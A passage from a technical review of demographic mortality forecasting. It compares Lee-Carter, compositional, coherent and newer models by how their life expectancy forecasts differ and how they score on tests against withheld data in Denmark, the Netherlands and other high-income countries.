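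The α-transformation lies between these two choices. Lim and colleagues found that its errors were similar to those of the log-ratio, but this is weak evidence that the choice hardly matters. The best α for women was 0.10 or less in 19 of the 31 populations, so the two transformations were often nearly the same, and eight test years gave the forecasts little time to diverge. In the three-row example, switching between the log-ratio and the untransformed shares changes life expectancy by only 0.2 years after 20 years.

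### Which assumption is true

The algebra cannot show which model's assumption about the future pace of improvement is right, and the fit to past data helps little. In a 2017 paper, Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to the average mortality of women in 15 Western European countries from 1960 to 2011. A straight line explained 99.6 percent of the variation in the Lee-Carter time index and 97.1 percent in the index from compositional data analysis. The two indexes cannot both be exactly straight, but over 50 years both can look straight enough that a forecaster would accept either model.

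The historical evidence is also mixed. Faster improvement at older ages led Li and colleagues to rotate the Lee-Carter age pattern, and it favours models that allow acceleration. More recent evidence counts against them. *The slowdown in mortality improvement rates 2011–2017* (Djeundje, Haberman and colleagues, 2022) reports that improvement in developed countries has slowed since 2010, most markedly over age 50. *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries* (Zheng, van Raalte and Sasson, 2026) describes recent slowdowns in several high-income countries.

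Part of the slowdown in life expectancy may be an effect of the measure itself. In *Stagnation or Measurement Artefact?*, Vaz, Muszynska-Spielauer and Luy note that life expectancy responds less to falling mortality as the improvements shift to older ages, and they question whether the weak gains of 2010–2019 in countries such as the United States, Britain and Canada are entirely real. Vaupel and Canudas Romo's formula supports this reasoning, since an avoided death adds fewer years when remaining life expectancy is short. But shorter remaining lifetimes cannot explain the slower improvement in death rates themselves that Djeundje and colleagues found.

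A lasting slowdown would make all three forecasts in the example too high. The forecast from log probabilities would have the smallest error, because it assumes only that improvement continues at its past pace. If the slowdown is temporary and improvement at older ages speeds up again, that forecast would be the most likely to be too low.

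## Forecasts from the same data under different models

In the three-row example, forecasts from the same two life tables were 1.7 years apart 40 years after the last data. In real populations, the gap after only 25 years ranges from less than one year to more than six. Its size depends on the country, the quantity the forecaster extrapolates, and choices required under any model, such as the first year of data to use.

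### Five quantities in 18 countries

Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues' 2019 comparison varied only the quantity being forecast and its matching transformation. They used data for 1960–2014 from 17 countries, separating East from West Germany and women from men, which gives 36 populations. For each population they made five forecasts, from death rates, probabilities of dying, survivors, life-table deaths and life expectancy. They used the same Lee-Carter type of calculation for the four quantities that vary by age, with one main component and a straight line through the time index. For life expectancy they extended a straight line.

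The table gives the forecast gains in life expectancy, in years, for six of the 36 populations in each of two decades.

| Population and decade | Death rates | Probabilities of dying | Life-table deaths | Survivors | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese women, 2015–2025 | 2.09 | 2.15 | 3.42 | 3.49 | 3.01 |
| Japanese women, 2025–2035 | 1.88 | 1.95 | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.01 |
| Japanese men, 2015–2025 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.61 |
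| Japanese men, 2025–2035 | 1.82 | 1.87 | 3.04 | 3.07 | 2.61 |
| Portuguese women, 2015–2025 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 2.14 | 2.23 | 3.23 |
| Portuguese women, 2025–2035 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 2.02 | 2.18 | 3.23 |
| French women, 2015–2025 | 1.66 | 1.69 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| French women, 2025–2035 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 2.27 | 2.30 | 2.25 |
| US women, 2015–2025 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| US women, 2025–2035 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.51 |
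| Danish men, 2015–2025 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Danish men, 2025–2035 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.42 |

Forecasts from death rates gave the smallest gains in life expectancy in all 36 populations and both decades. The gains from probabilities of dying were within 0.07 years of these everywhere, and equal to them for US women and Danish men in the first decade. The other three quantities gave clearly larger gains. Averaged over the 18 female populations, life expectancy rises by 1.5 years between 2015 and 2025 in the forecasts from death rates and by 2.1 years in those from life-table deaths.

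The quantity that gave the highest forecast varied by population, so only the low end of the range is predictable. In the first decade, forecasts based on life expectancy showed the largest gain in 19 populations, those based on life-table deaths in 16, and those based on survivors in one, Japanese women.

Japanese women held the world record for life expectancy in 2000, and the record has risen by about 2.5 years a decade since 1840. In the forecast based on death rates, they gain 2.1 years in a decade, so the record would rise more slowly unless another country overtook Japan. In the other three forecasts, they gain at least 3.0 years a decade, so the record would rise faster than it has in the past. Japan's own life expectancy rose by an average of 3.0 years a decade over the fitting period, but part of that gain came from catching up with the leading countries and could not continue once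 Japan held the record.

By 2040 the highest and lowest of the five forecasts differ by 0.8 years for Danish men, the smallest gap in the study, and by 6.1 years for Portuguese women, the largest. Different gains after 2015 account for only a little over four of those 6.1 years, and the rest probably comes from the starting level. A straight line fitted to Portuguese life expectancy rises by 3.2 years a decade, twice the current pace implied by death rates, so the past trend must have been flattening. A line fitted to a flattening curve ends above it, so the forecast starts too high. Starting from the observed life expectancy would remove that part of the gap.

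Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues expect the ordering to hold in any population where mortality is falling, and the gap to widen with the forecast horizon. They caution that the ordering may not hold for modified models, such as those that use data from other countries or let the pace of improvement change. All the populations they studied had fairly steady declines in mortality.

Basellini and Camarda found a similar ordering with different models. They forecast life expectancy in Sweden and Switzerland to 2050 with their three-component model of deaths, Oeppen's method, Lee-Carter, and Hyndman and Ullah's extension of Lee-Carter. For both sexes in both countries, their own model gave higher life expectancy than Lee-Carter and its extension, which model death rates. Compared with Oeppen's method, which also models deaths, it gave higher life expectancy for men and lower for women.

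### Denmark's broken trend

In the 1950s Denmark had one of the highest life expectancies in the world. Female life expectancy then rose by 0.18 years a year until 1977, by only 0.04 until 1995, and by 0.24 after that. Male life expectancy rose by only 0.05 years a year from 1954 to 1992 and has risen by 0.28 since. Researchers attribute the women's stagnation mainly to high death rates among women born between the two world wars, many of whom smoked. A straight line fits these changing rates badly, and its slope depends on which years the forecaster includes.

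Bergeron-Boucher, Basellini and colleagues (2020), in *Alternative Forecasts of Danish Life Expectancy*, compared eleven models on Danish data. Two of them forecast only cohort life expectancy. The nine that forecast period life expectancy fall into these groups:

- **Death rates:** a separate random walk for each age, Lee-Carter, and Li and Lee's coherent version.
- **Life-table deaths:** Oeppen's method and its coherent version.
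- **Moments of the distribution of ages at death:** the maximum entropy model, which forecasts a few summary statistics, such as the mean and the variance, and rebuilds the whole distribution from them.
- **Life expectancy:** a constant yearly increase at the past Danish pace, the double-gap model, and a rise of 2.2 years a decade, which is the pace of the female world record since 1960.

The models were fitted to data from 1960–2016 and used to forecast 50 years ahead. Lee-Carter was also fitted to data from 1990 onwards, as in the official Danish forecast. Forecast life expectancy in 2066 ranged from 87.2 to 95.3 years for women and from 83.9 to 91.4 for men. Lee-Carter fitted to the full period gave the lowest forecast for both sexes, and the world-record pace gave the highest.

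That top forecast takes its slope from record life expectancy and ignores the Danish trend, so it is hardly a forecast from the same data. Without it, the range shrinks from 8.1 to 3.4 years for women and from 7.5 to 3.9 years for men.

The forecasts from the remaining eight models all depend on the fitting period. The table shows forecast life expectancy in 2066 for fitting periods that start in three different years and end in 2016.

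| Model | Women, from 1960 | Women, from 1975 | Women, from 1990 | Men, from 1960 | Men, from 1975 | Men, from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk for each age | 89.0 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| Lee-Carter | 87.2 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 87.5 |
| Li and Lee | 87.9 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 88.1 |
| Oeppen's method | 89.2 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 89.7 |
| Coherent version of Oeppen's method | 89.9 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
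| Maximum entropy | 89.8 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Constant increase | 90.6 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 92.2 |
| Double gap | 90.5 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 93.5 | 90.3 |

For Danish men, starting the data in 1990 instead of 1960 raises the Lee-Carter forecast by 3.6 years, nearly as much as the 3.9 years between the lowest and highest models fitted from 1960. The double-gap model is the least stable. Its forecast for women rises from 90.5 to 96.2 years when the data start in 1975, then falls to 93.0 when they start in 1990. The starting year changes the two coherent models' forecasts for women by only 0.9 and 0.3 years, because most of their trend comes from a group of countries (Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom). For men, however, their forecasts change by about four years, as much as those of most other models.

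The women's figures for constant increase differ because the average slope depends on the starting year. Averaging the slopes of the three segments over 1960–2016 gives a rise of about 0.16 years per year. Starting in 1990 raises the average to about 0.20, because only five of the slow years remain. Over half a century, the difference adds up to about two years, close to the 1.9 years in the table.

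The reason to start the fitting period in 1990 is that Denmark's stagnation came from particular generations who smoked, and those generations are dying out. But the fast rise since 1995 is partly a recovery from the same stagnation, and it should end once Denmark has caught up with its neighbours. If the fitting period covers both the slowdown and the recovery, they offset each other. Bergeron-Boucher, Basellini and colleagues prefer long periods for this reason, and their tests on past data mostly supported this.

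The disagreement between models had little effect on the Danish pension age, at least under the rules in force in 2020. The law aimed at an average of 14.5 years on a pension. In 2016 the pension age was 65, but remaining life expectancy did not fall to 14.5 years until age 72. Parliament set the pension age 15 years ahead and could raise it by at most one year every five years. Under all the forecasts that give death rates by age, the pension age stays too low for the target until mid-century even with the largest permitted increases, so a government following the rule would raise it by the maximum whichever of these models it used.

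### Ten Dutch projections and six Dutch forecasts

Life expectancy in the Netherlands also rose unevenly. Women's rose little between 1980 and 2000, while men's rose more slowly than in other countries until 2000 and faster afterwards. Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of different mortality forecasting methods and explicit assumptions*, collected ten published projections of Dutch life expectancy in 2050. Four came from Dutch sources: Statistics Netherlands, the Actuarial Society, the public health institute RIVM, and the demographers Janssen, van Wissen and Kunst. The other six came from international work, including three variants of de Beer's TOPALS model, which moves each country's probabilities of dying towards a smooth target based on Japanese women.

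| Projection | Fitting period | Women, 2050 | Men, 2050 | Distinctive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPALS 3 | 1976–2006 | 92.1 | 89.1 | As TOPALS 2, but countries approach the target twice as fast |
| European Demographic Datasheet | 1980–2010 | 91.8 | 87.7 | Younger generations stay healthier than their elders were |
| TOPALS 2 | 1976–2006 | 88.4 | 84.7 | Trend of 15 European countries |
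| RIVM | 1970–2006 | 88.1 | 83.8 | Smoking projected separately, with ten other countries |
| Eurostat | 1960–2009 | 88.0 | 84.0 | Death rates in EU countries converge by 2100 |
| Janssen, van Wissen and Kunst | 1970–2006 | 87.4 | 83.6 | Smoking projected separately, with ten other countries |
| Actuarial Society | 1988–2008 | 87.3 | 85.5 | Eight-year trend first, 20-year trend later |
| TOPALS 1 | 1976–2006 | 86.6 | 82.9 | Dutch trend alone |
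| Statistics Netherlands | 1970–2009 | 86.6 | 83.7 | Separate trends by cause of death |
| UPE, a European research project | about 1970–2000 | 86.4 | 82.5 | Same rate of decline in all countries from 2030 |

The highest and lowest projections differ by 5.7 years for women and 6.6 for men. Dutch life expectancy in 2009 was 82.7 years for women and 78.5 for men. For women, the highest projection implies a gain from the 2009 level two and a half times as large as the lowest does.

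Stoeldraijer and colleagues then ran six methods themselves, fitting each to data from 1970–2009 and using the death rates observed in 2009 as jump-off rates.

| Method | Women at birth, 2050 | Men at birth, 2050 | Women at 65, 2050 | Men at 65, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line for each age | 86.5 | 83.3 | 23.7 | 20.2 |
| Lee-Carter | 87.4 | 83.8 | 24.4 | 20.6 |
| Li and Lee | 87.7 | 85.0 | 24.5 | 22.0 |
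| Lee-Carter with a cohort term | 87.8 | 83.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Smoking projected separately | 88.6 | 84.2 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| Statistics Netherlands, by cause of death | 86.6 | 83.7 | 23.6 | 21.1 |

These forecasts of life expectancy at birth differ by only 2.1 years for women and 1.8 for men. Stoeldraijer and colleagues concluded from this that a forecaster's explicit assumptions matter more than the method.

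The differences look larger from a pension fund's point of view. Remaining life expectancy at 65 was 17.4 years for Dutch men in 2009, and the forecast increase ranges from 2.8 to 4.6 years. The number of extra pension years a fund must finance is therefore about two-thirds greater under the highest forecast than under the lowest, although both use the same data and starting rates.

### Fitting period and jump-off rates

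Stoeldraijer (2019), in *Mortality forecasting in the context of non-linear past mortality trends*, later measured the effect of the fitting period by fitting the same models to data starting in 1970 and ending in 2001, 2006 or 2011. The Lee-Carter forecast of Dutch male life expectancy in 2050 was 80.5 years with data to 2001, 82.7 with data to 2006 and 84.2 with data to 2011. The ten extra years of data raised the forecast by 3.7 years, twice the spread between the six methods. Male life expectancy had climbed quickly in those years, which lifted both the starting point and the slope of the forecast. For Dutch women the forecast rose by 1.5 years, less than the spread between methods.

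Forecasts change more when the model gives more weight to recent years. The coherent functional data method, which extends Hyndman and Ullah's approach to a group of countries, weights the latest data most heavily. With the widest group of countries, its life expectancy forecast for Dutch men rose from 81.1 to 82.6 and then to 86.1 years.

Statistical offices use very different data periods and long-run assumptions. In the forecasts that Stoeldraijer and colleagues reviewed, Sweden used 13 years of data to forecast 48 years ahead, and France used 15 years to forecast to 2060. Norway and the United Kingdom used 109 years. Some offices set the long-run decline in death rates by judgement. The United Kingdom assumed that death rates would eventually fall by 1.0 percent a year, and Ireland assumed 1.5 percent. With about ten years of life lost per death, these declines would raise life expectancy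 by roughly 0.10 and 0.15 years a year, a difference of two years after four decades.

Jump-off rates have a smaller effect. When Stoeldraijer and colleagues started the straight-line forecast from the model's fitted death rates for 2009 instead of the observed ones, life expectancy in 2050 fell by 1.0 year for men and 0.5 for women. In Li and Lee's model, it fell by 0.5 years for men and 0.2 for women. The fitted line had lagged behind the recent rapid improvement, so its rates for 2009 were too high. A rate that starts 10 percent too high stays 10 percent too high throughout the forecast.

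Observed rates also have a drawback, because an unusual final year, such as one with a bad influenza season, shifts the entire forecast. Stoeldraijer compared jump-off rates for eight European countries, as mentioned in the first section, and found that averaging the last few observed years made forecasts more stable from one update to the next, but using the last observed year alone was usually more accurate.

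### Reference countries and smoking

Coherent models reduce the influence of a country's own irregular past but require a choice of which countries to include. Stoeldraijer tried three groups in Li and Lee's model. With data to 2001, the forecast life expectancy of Dutch women in 2050 was 86.0 years using all countries with sufficient data in the Human Mortality Database, 88.6 using Western Europe, and 90.0 using the ten countries with the highest life expectancy. Female life expectancy in the widest group, which includes Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states, rose by 0.18 years a year between 1970 and 2011, compared with 0.24 in the top ten.

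The four-year gap shrank to 1.2 years with data to 2011, so the choice of group mattered far more to a forecaster in 2001 than it did ten years later. De Beer's projections also depend on which countries are used. Replacing the Dutch trend with that of 15 European countries, as TOPALS 2 does, adds 1.8 years to projected life expectancy for both sexes.

Smoking accounts for much of the irregularity in the Dutch trend. Forecasters can treat it separately by estimating what share of deaths at each age is due to smoking, using lung cancer deaths as a guide. They then remove those deaths, apply Lee-Carter to the rest, and add back an assumed future share of smoking deaths. This raises the forecast of life expectancy in 2050 by 1.2 years for women and 0.4 years for men, compared with ordinary Lee-Carter.

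The sexes differ because Dutch men took up and quit smoking earlier than women. The trend that Lee-Carter extends already includes the benefit of men quitting. Among women, deaths from smoking had not yet peaked, so the past trend mostly reflects the harm from smoking, and extrapolating it projects that harm into the future. The method helps only if the forecaster can predict smoking deaths better than total mortality. That is plausible for the next few decades, since today's older smokers have already done most of their smoking, but much less plausible for 2050.

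### Whether assumptions matter more than method

The Dutch conclusion rests on comparing a range of about six years across ten published projections with a range of about two years across six methods applied to identical data. But the published projections differ in method as well as in assumptions. Stoeldraijer and colleagues attribute the two highest, TOPALS 3 and the European Demographic Datasheet, to methods that do something other than extend trends in death rates. Without those two, the published range falls to 2.0 years for women and 3.0 for men. For women, that is no wider than the range of the six methods, even though the remaining eight projections use different fitting periods, jump-off rates and reference countries. For men, it is still wider by more than a year.

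Method and assumption are also hard to separate. TOPALS 2 and TOPALS 3 use the same model, fitting period and group of countries, and differ only in how fast each country approaches the target. Yet their forecasts are 3.7 years apart for women and 4.4 for men. A forecaster could call that speed an assumption, and it would then be the most important one in the comparison. But it affects the forecast pace of improvement, as does the choice of quantity to model in the 18-country study, where a model of life-table deaths builds in accelerating improvement and a model of death rates rules it out.

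Stoeldraijer and colleagues compared six methods that all extrapolate death rates, and they note that extrapolating life expectancy itself would generally give higher forecasts. Their finding therefore applies to the choice among rate-based methods and does not contradict Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues, who varied the quantity being extrapolated and kept the fitting period fixed.

The table compares the two kinds of sensitivity for countries that appear in both Stoeldraijer's thesis and the 18-country study. The middle column shows how much the Lee-Carter forecast for 2050 varies depending on whether the data end in 2001, 2006 or 2011. The last column shows the difference between the largest and smallest gains from 2015 to 2035 among the five quantities.

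| Population | Effect of fitting period (years) | Effect of quantity extended (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish women | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| French women | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Italian men | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| French men | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Dutch women | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Norwegian men | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Dutch men | 3.7 | 0.9 |

For Dutch and Norwegian men, whose life expectancy rose unevenly, the choice of fitting period matters three to four times as much as the choice of quantity. For Spanish and French women the quantity matters more, and the Spanish Lee-Carter forecast is 91.0 years whichever year the data end. The Netherlands is therefore an unusually favourable case for the claim that assumptions matter more. The columns also cover different horizons, about 40 to 50 years for the fitting period and 20 for the quantity. Because the gap between quantities widens with time, equal horizons would make the choice of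 quantity look more important in every row.

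## Tests on withheld data

The comparisons in the previous section show how much forecasts differ, but not which is most accurate. To test accuracy without waiting decades, researchers fit each model to the earlier years of a data series and compare its forecasts with the later years. Fitting random variation in the early years therefore does not improve a model's results.

### How the tests work

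The simplest test uses one cut-off year, and the result can depend heavily on which year the researcher picks. A rolling test uses several cut-offs. In their 2025 comparison, Shang and Haberman withheld the last 20 years of data in each of 24 countries. They forecast all 20 years, then moved the cut-off forward one year at a time, forecasting the remaining years each time, until only one was left. For each population, this gives 20 forecasts one year ahead but only one forecast 20 years ahead.

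Many tests give more weight to short-range forecasts than to long-range ones. In their 18-country study, Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues used horizons of 5 to 25 years and scored each horizon on every year up to it. The forecasts are therefore 13 years ahead on average for the 25-year horizon, and only eight years ahead on average over all the horizons.

A test can also overstate a model's accuracy if the withheld years influence how the model is built. This happens when a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the smallest error on those years. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings on a separate validation period, as forecasters do when they pick α for the α-transformation.

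### Five quantities in 18 countries

Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues tested the five kinds of forecast they had compared. The data start in 1960, the cut-off years run from 1989 to 2009, and every test ends in 2014. They calculated the RMSE of life expectancy at birth for each horizon, then averaged over the horizons. The table gives the averages for women and men and the results for seven of the 36 populations, all in years.

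| Population | Death rates | Probabilities of dying | Life-table deaths | Survivors | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 18-country average | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Men, 18-country average | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Swedish women | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Japanese women | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.88 | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| Danish women | 1.17 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
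| Portuguese women | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| Portuguese men | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Japanese men | 0.59 | 0.62 | 1.59 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| East German men | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.22 | 2.11 | 1.93 |

The rate-based models were the most accurate on average for women and the least accurate for men. Men's life expectancy rose unusually fast between 1990 and 2014, as men closed part of the gap with women. Models fitted to earlier decades, when gains were slower, mostly forecast too little improvement, and the rate-based models, which forecast the smallest gains, underestimated it most. In every country except Japan, the most accurate forecast for men came from a model of one of the other three quantities.

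For Japanese women, the model of death rates had an error of 0.67 years, against 1.88 for the model of life-table deaths. Life-table deaths give higher forecasts, so their larger error means those forecasts were too high, whereas the usual complaint is that forecasts from death rates are too low. Part of Japan's past gain came from catching up with the leading countries, so the death-rate model, whose gains shrink over time, suits its history better than a model whose gains stay constant or grow. Japan is an extreme case, but death rates gave more accurate forecasts than life-table deaths for women in 11 of the 18 countries, including France, Finland and Switzerland.

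Averaged over both sexes, the model that extrapolates life expectancy in a straight line has the smallest error, 0.79 years, followed by the models of survivors (0.83), life-table deaths (0.90), and death rates and probabilities of dying (both 0.91). The best and worst models differ by only 0.12 years, or about six weeks. A single model's error varies far more between populations. The error of the death-rate model ranges from 0.17 years for Swedish women to 2.35 for East German men. No model forecast East German men well, because none could predict the effects of reunification.

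Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues used a procedure called the model confidence set to check whether the differences could be due to chance. It drops the worst model repeatedly until the remaining models do not differ significantly in accuracy. The model of death rates remained in the set for women in 11 countries and for men in one, while the straight line remained for women in four countries and for men in 15. These counts overstate the strength of the evidence. The procedure compares errors across horizons, and horizons that all end in 2014 share most of their test years. The countries are not independent trials either, because men's mortality fell quickly in nearly all of them at the same time.

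### Variants of the Lee-Carter model

Booth and colleagues tested five versions of the rate-based approach in ten countries. They fitted each version to data up to 1985 and forecast 1986–2000 separately for women and men. The table shows the mean absolute errors in log death rates and in life expectancy.

| Method | Log death rates, men | Log death rates, women | Life expectancy, men | Life expectancy, women |
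|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lee-Carter | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Lee and Miller | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Booth, Maindonald and Smith | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Hyndman and Ullah | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| De Jong and Tickle | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

An error of 0.15 in the logarithm means that a forecast death rate is typically about 16 percent too high or 14 percent too low. All four later methods forecast death rates significantly better than the original, and they hardly differed from one another. For life expectancy, the five methods did not differ significantly, and Lee and Miller's version had a larger error than the original for men.

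The results for death rates and life expectancy differ because errors at different ages can cancel out in life expectancy, and because errors at young ages barely affect it. For Finnish women, the original method's forecast death rates were typically about half the actual ones, but the forecast life expectancy was only 0.52 years too high. Most of the error was at young ages, where few people die. For Australian men, the forecast death rates were too low on average, which would normally make life expectancy too high, but forecast life expectancy was 1.09 years too low. The method's death rates tend to be much too low at young ages and slightly too high at older ages, and life expectancy depends mostly on the older ages. Booth and colleagues concluded that the finer differences in accuracy for life expectancy are "largely a matter of luck".

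They also tried all 24 combinations of three fitting periods, four ways of adjusting the time index (including none) and two kinds of jump-off rates. The mean absolute error for life expectancy varied by a factor of almost four:

| Fitting period | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| From 1900, or 1921 for Australia and Canada | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| From 1950 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| From a year between 1962 and 1976 chosen for each population | 0.48 | 0.54 |

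The other choices mattered a great deal with the long fitting period but hardly at all with the short one. The worst of the 24 combinations used the long period, left the time index unadjusted and started from the model's fitted rates. The unadjusted index falls too slowly over a long period and also gives too low a life expectancy in the starting year, so the forecast starts below actual life expectancy and then falls further behind it.

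Recent trends are a good guide to the next 15 years, but Booth and colleagues caution that a different pattern may emerge beyond that, so the success of short fitting periods may not carry over to longer forecasts. All five methods forecast men's life expectancy too low, by 0.6 to 1.0 years on average, while for women the average error was within 0.3 years of zero. The same difference between the sexes appeared in the 18-country test, which overlaps with this one in the 1990s.

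### Borrowing trends from other countries

Coherent forecasts assume that mortality in neighbouring countries will not diverge indefinitely, and a test can show whether this assumption improves accuracy. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues (2017) fitted four models to women's mortality in 15 Western European countries from 1960 to 1994, then forecast 1995–2011.

| Model | Mean absolute error (years) | Bias (years) | Countries where it was most accurate |
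|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 0.44 | −0.24 | 3 |
| Li and Lee's coherent version | 0.38 | −0.16 | 3 |
| Oeppen's method | 0.44 | +0.06 | 4 |
| Coherent version of Oeppen's method | 0.38 | +0.19 | 5 |

Adding a common trend reduced the average error by 0.06 years for both Lee-Carter and Oeppen's method. Much of this improvement comes from Denmark, where women's life expectancy began to recover from a long stagnation at about the end of the fitting period. Lee-Carter extended the stagnation and had an error of 1.06 years, compared with 0.27 for the coherent version, which relies on the trend of the whole group. Without Denmark, the coherent version reduces the average error from 0.39 to 0.38 years for Lee-Carter and from 0.43 to 0.40 for Oeppen's method.

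In contrast, a common trend made forecasts worse for Dutch women, who fell below the group's average after 1994. The coherent version of Oeppen's method had an error of 0.76 years, compared with 0.31 years for the method without a common trend. A common trend therefore improves forecasts when a country returns to its group but makes them worse when the country's position changes permanently, and a forecaster cannot easily tell in advance which will happen.

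Forecasts based on death rates and on life-table deaths were equally accurate in the 2017 test, but those based on death rates were more accurate for women in the 2019 test. Some of the difference comes from the choice of countries, since Japan was only in the later test. Leaving out Japan alone narrows the gap in the 2019 averages from 0.15 to 0.09 years. The later test also included the United States and Australia, where death rates did better too.

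The two kinds of model also tended to err in different directions. Li and Lee's forecasts of life expectancy for 2011 were too low in 13 of the 15 countries, while those from the coherent version of Oeppen's method were too low in six. An insurer that sells annuities loses money when people live longer than forecast, so it might prefer the model with less downward bias even though the average errors are equal.

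### Two models from 2026

More recent models pool data from the whole Human Mortality Database. Clark (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Mortality*, arranges the log-odds of dying in a tensor, here a table with dimensions for sex, age, country and year. Clark splits the table into age and sex patterns shared by all countries and a set of weights for each country and year, then compresses each set into five numbers.

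Each of the five numbers has a level and a yearly drift. Clark estimates them with a Kalman filter, which revises its estimates as each new year of data arrives. In the forecast, the drift moves towards a target that gives 80 percent weight to the average trend across the database and 20 percent to the country's own trend. In the median case, the gap between the drift and its target shrinks by a fifth each year, so about a tenth of it is left after ten years. The long-run forecast therefore depends mostly on other countries' trends.

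Clark tested the model with cut-offs every ten years from 1960 to 2010 and forecasts up to 15 years ahead, leaving out years of war and epidemic. This gave 1,934 test points for the model and 1,914 for the two older methods. The table shows mean absolute errors in life expectancy, in years.

| Method | Women | Men | Both sexes | Bias | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor model | 1.28 | 1.63 | 1.44 | +0.35 | 0.60 |
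| Lee-Carter | 1.55 | 2.08 | 1.74 | −1.18 | 1.11 |
| Hyndman and Ullah | 1.33 | 1.65 | 1.44 | −0.66 | 0.84 |

The tensor model matched Hyndman and Ullah's method on life expectancy and did better on the gap between the sexes, because it forecasts women and men together. However, the withheld years may have influenced the model, because Clark derived the five numbers from all the observed years and picked the 80/20 split after trying 231 combinations.

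The tensor model's life expectancy forecasts were too high by 1.9 years on average with a 1980 cut-off and too low by 1.0 year with a 2000 cut-off. Testing only one of these cut-offs would therefore not have shown that the direction of the model's errors depends on the cut-off year.

Clark's other 2026 model, which Clark calls a flow field, forecasts along a path that countries tend to follow as their mortality falls. It moves a country along the path at the speed typical of other countries at the same level of mortality. To test it, Clark left out one of 48 countries at a time, built the path from the other 47, and forecast up to 50 years ahead from cut-offs ten years apart. Clark compared it with Lee-Carter, Hyndman and Ullah's method, and a reconstruction of the United Nations method. The 9,507 test points gave the following mean absolute errors and biases, in years.

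| Method | 1 to 5 years ahead | 26 to 50 years ahead | All horizons | Bias, all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 1.47 | 6.01 | 3.82 | −3.2 |
| Hyndman and Ullah | 1.09 | 6.79 | 4.09 | −3.5 |
| Reconstructed UN method | 1.10 | 7.13 | 4.76 | +3.3 |
| Flow field | 2.98 | 5.01 | 4.10 | +1.1 |

The errors are several times larger than in the 18-country test because the horizons are longer and the database includes countries with much less regular mortality, such as Russia. The ranking reverses at a horizon of about 12 years. Following a country's own recent trend helps up to that point, but further ahead the trend becomes less reliable and the experience of other countries is a better guide.

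The flow field's advantage at long horizons is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Clark ran Lee-Carter without adjusting the time index and started it from the fitted rates. That combination had the largest error of the 24 tested by Booth and colleagues when the data went back to 1900, and it is known to forecast life expectancy too low. The flow field also uses all available years from the other 47 countries, so a forecast from 1970 can apparently draw on how mortality fell elsewhere in the 1980s and 1990s, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have known.

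Despite this handicap, Lee-Carter had the smallest average error over all horizons. The flow field's clearest advantage is its smaller bias, which matters to a pension system that covers a whole country. Overestimates for some populations partly cancel out underestimates for others, but a pension system with one population cannot rely on this.

### Scores that disagree

Researchers who forecast the distribution of deaths often score the distribution itself instead of life expectancy. Shang and Haberman used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If d is the actual share of deaths at an age and f is the forecast share, the symmetric form is

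divergence = sum over ages of (d − f) × ln(d / f)

before averaging over ages and years. The divergence is zero only if the forecast is exactly right at every age.

This score can rank forecasts in the opposite order from their errors in life expectancy. Suppose the actual shares are those of the three-row life table, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, which give a life expectancy of 72.6 years. One forecaster predicts 0.115, 0.615 and 0.27, and another predicts 0.18, 0.39 and 0.43. The first forecast also gives 72.6 years, but its divergence is 0.19. The second gives 73.6 years, an error of one year, but its divergence is 0.005. The first forecast would be better for someone who needs only the average length of life, and the second would be far better for an insurer who needs to know how many people will reach 80.

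Shang and Haberman found that forecasts using the cumulative transformation, which adds up the deaths before transforming them, diverged less from the withheld data than those using the centred log-ratio at every horizon up to 20 years. Forecasts with six components were more accurate than those where a statistical rule chose a smaller number. Shang and Haberman did not test a rate-based model or report errors in life expectancy, so their results help a forecaster choose between deaths-based models but not between modelling deaths and modelling death rates.

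In the 18-country study, the best model also depended on how accuracy was measured. For women, the model of survivors gave the most accurate death rates by age, but the rate-based models gave the most accurate life expectancy. The rankings can differ because small errors in death rates can cancel out across many ages or add up at a few important ones when life expectancy is calculated.

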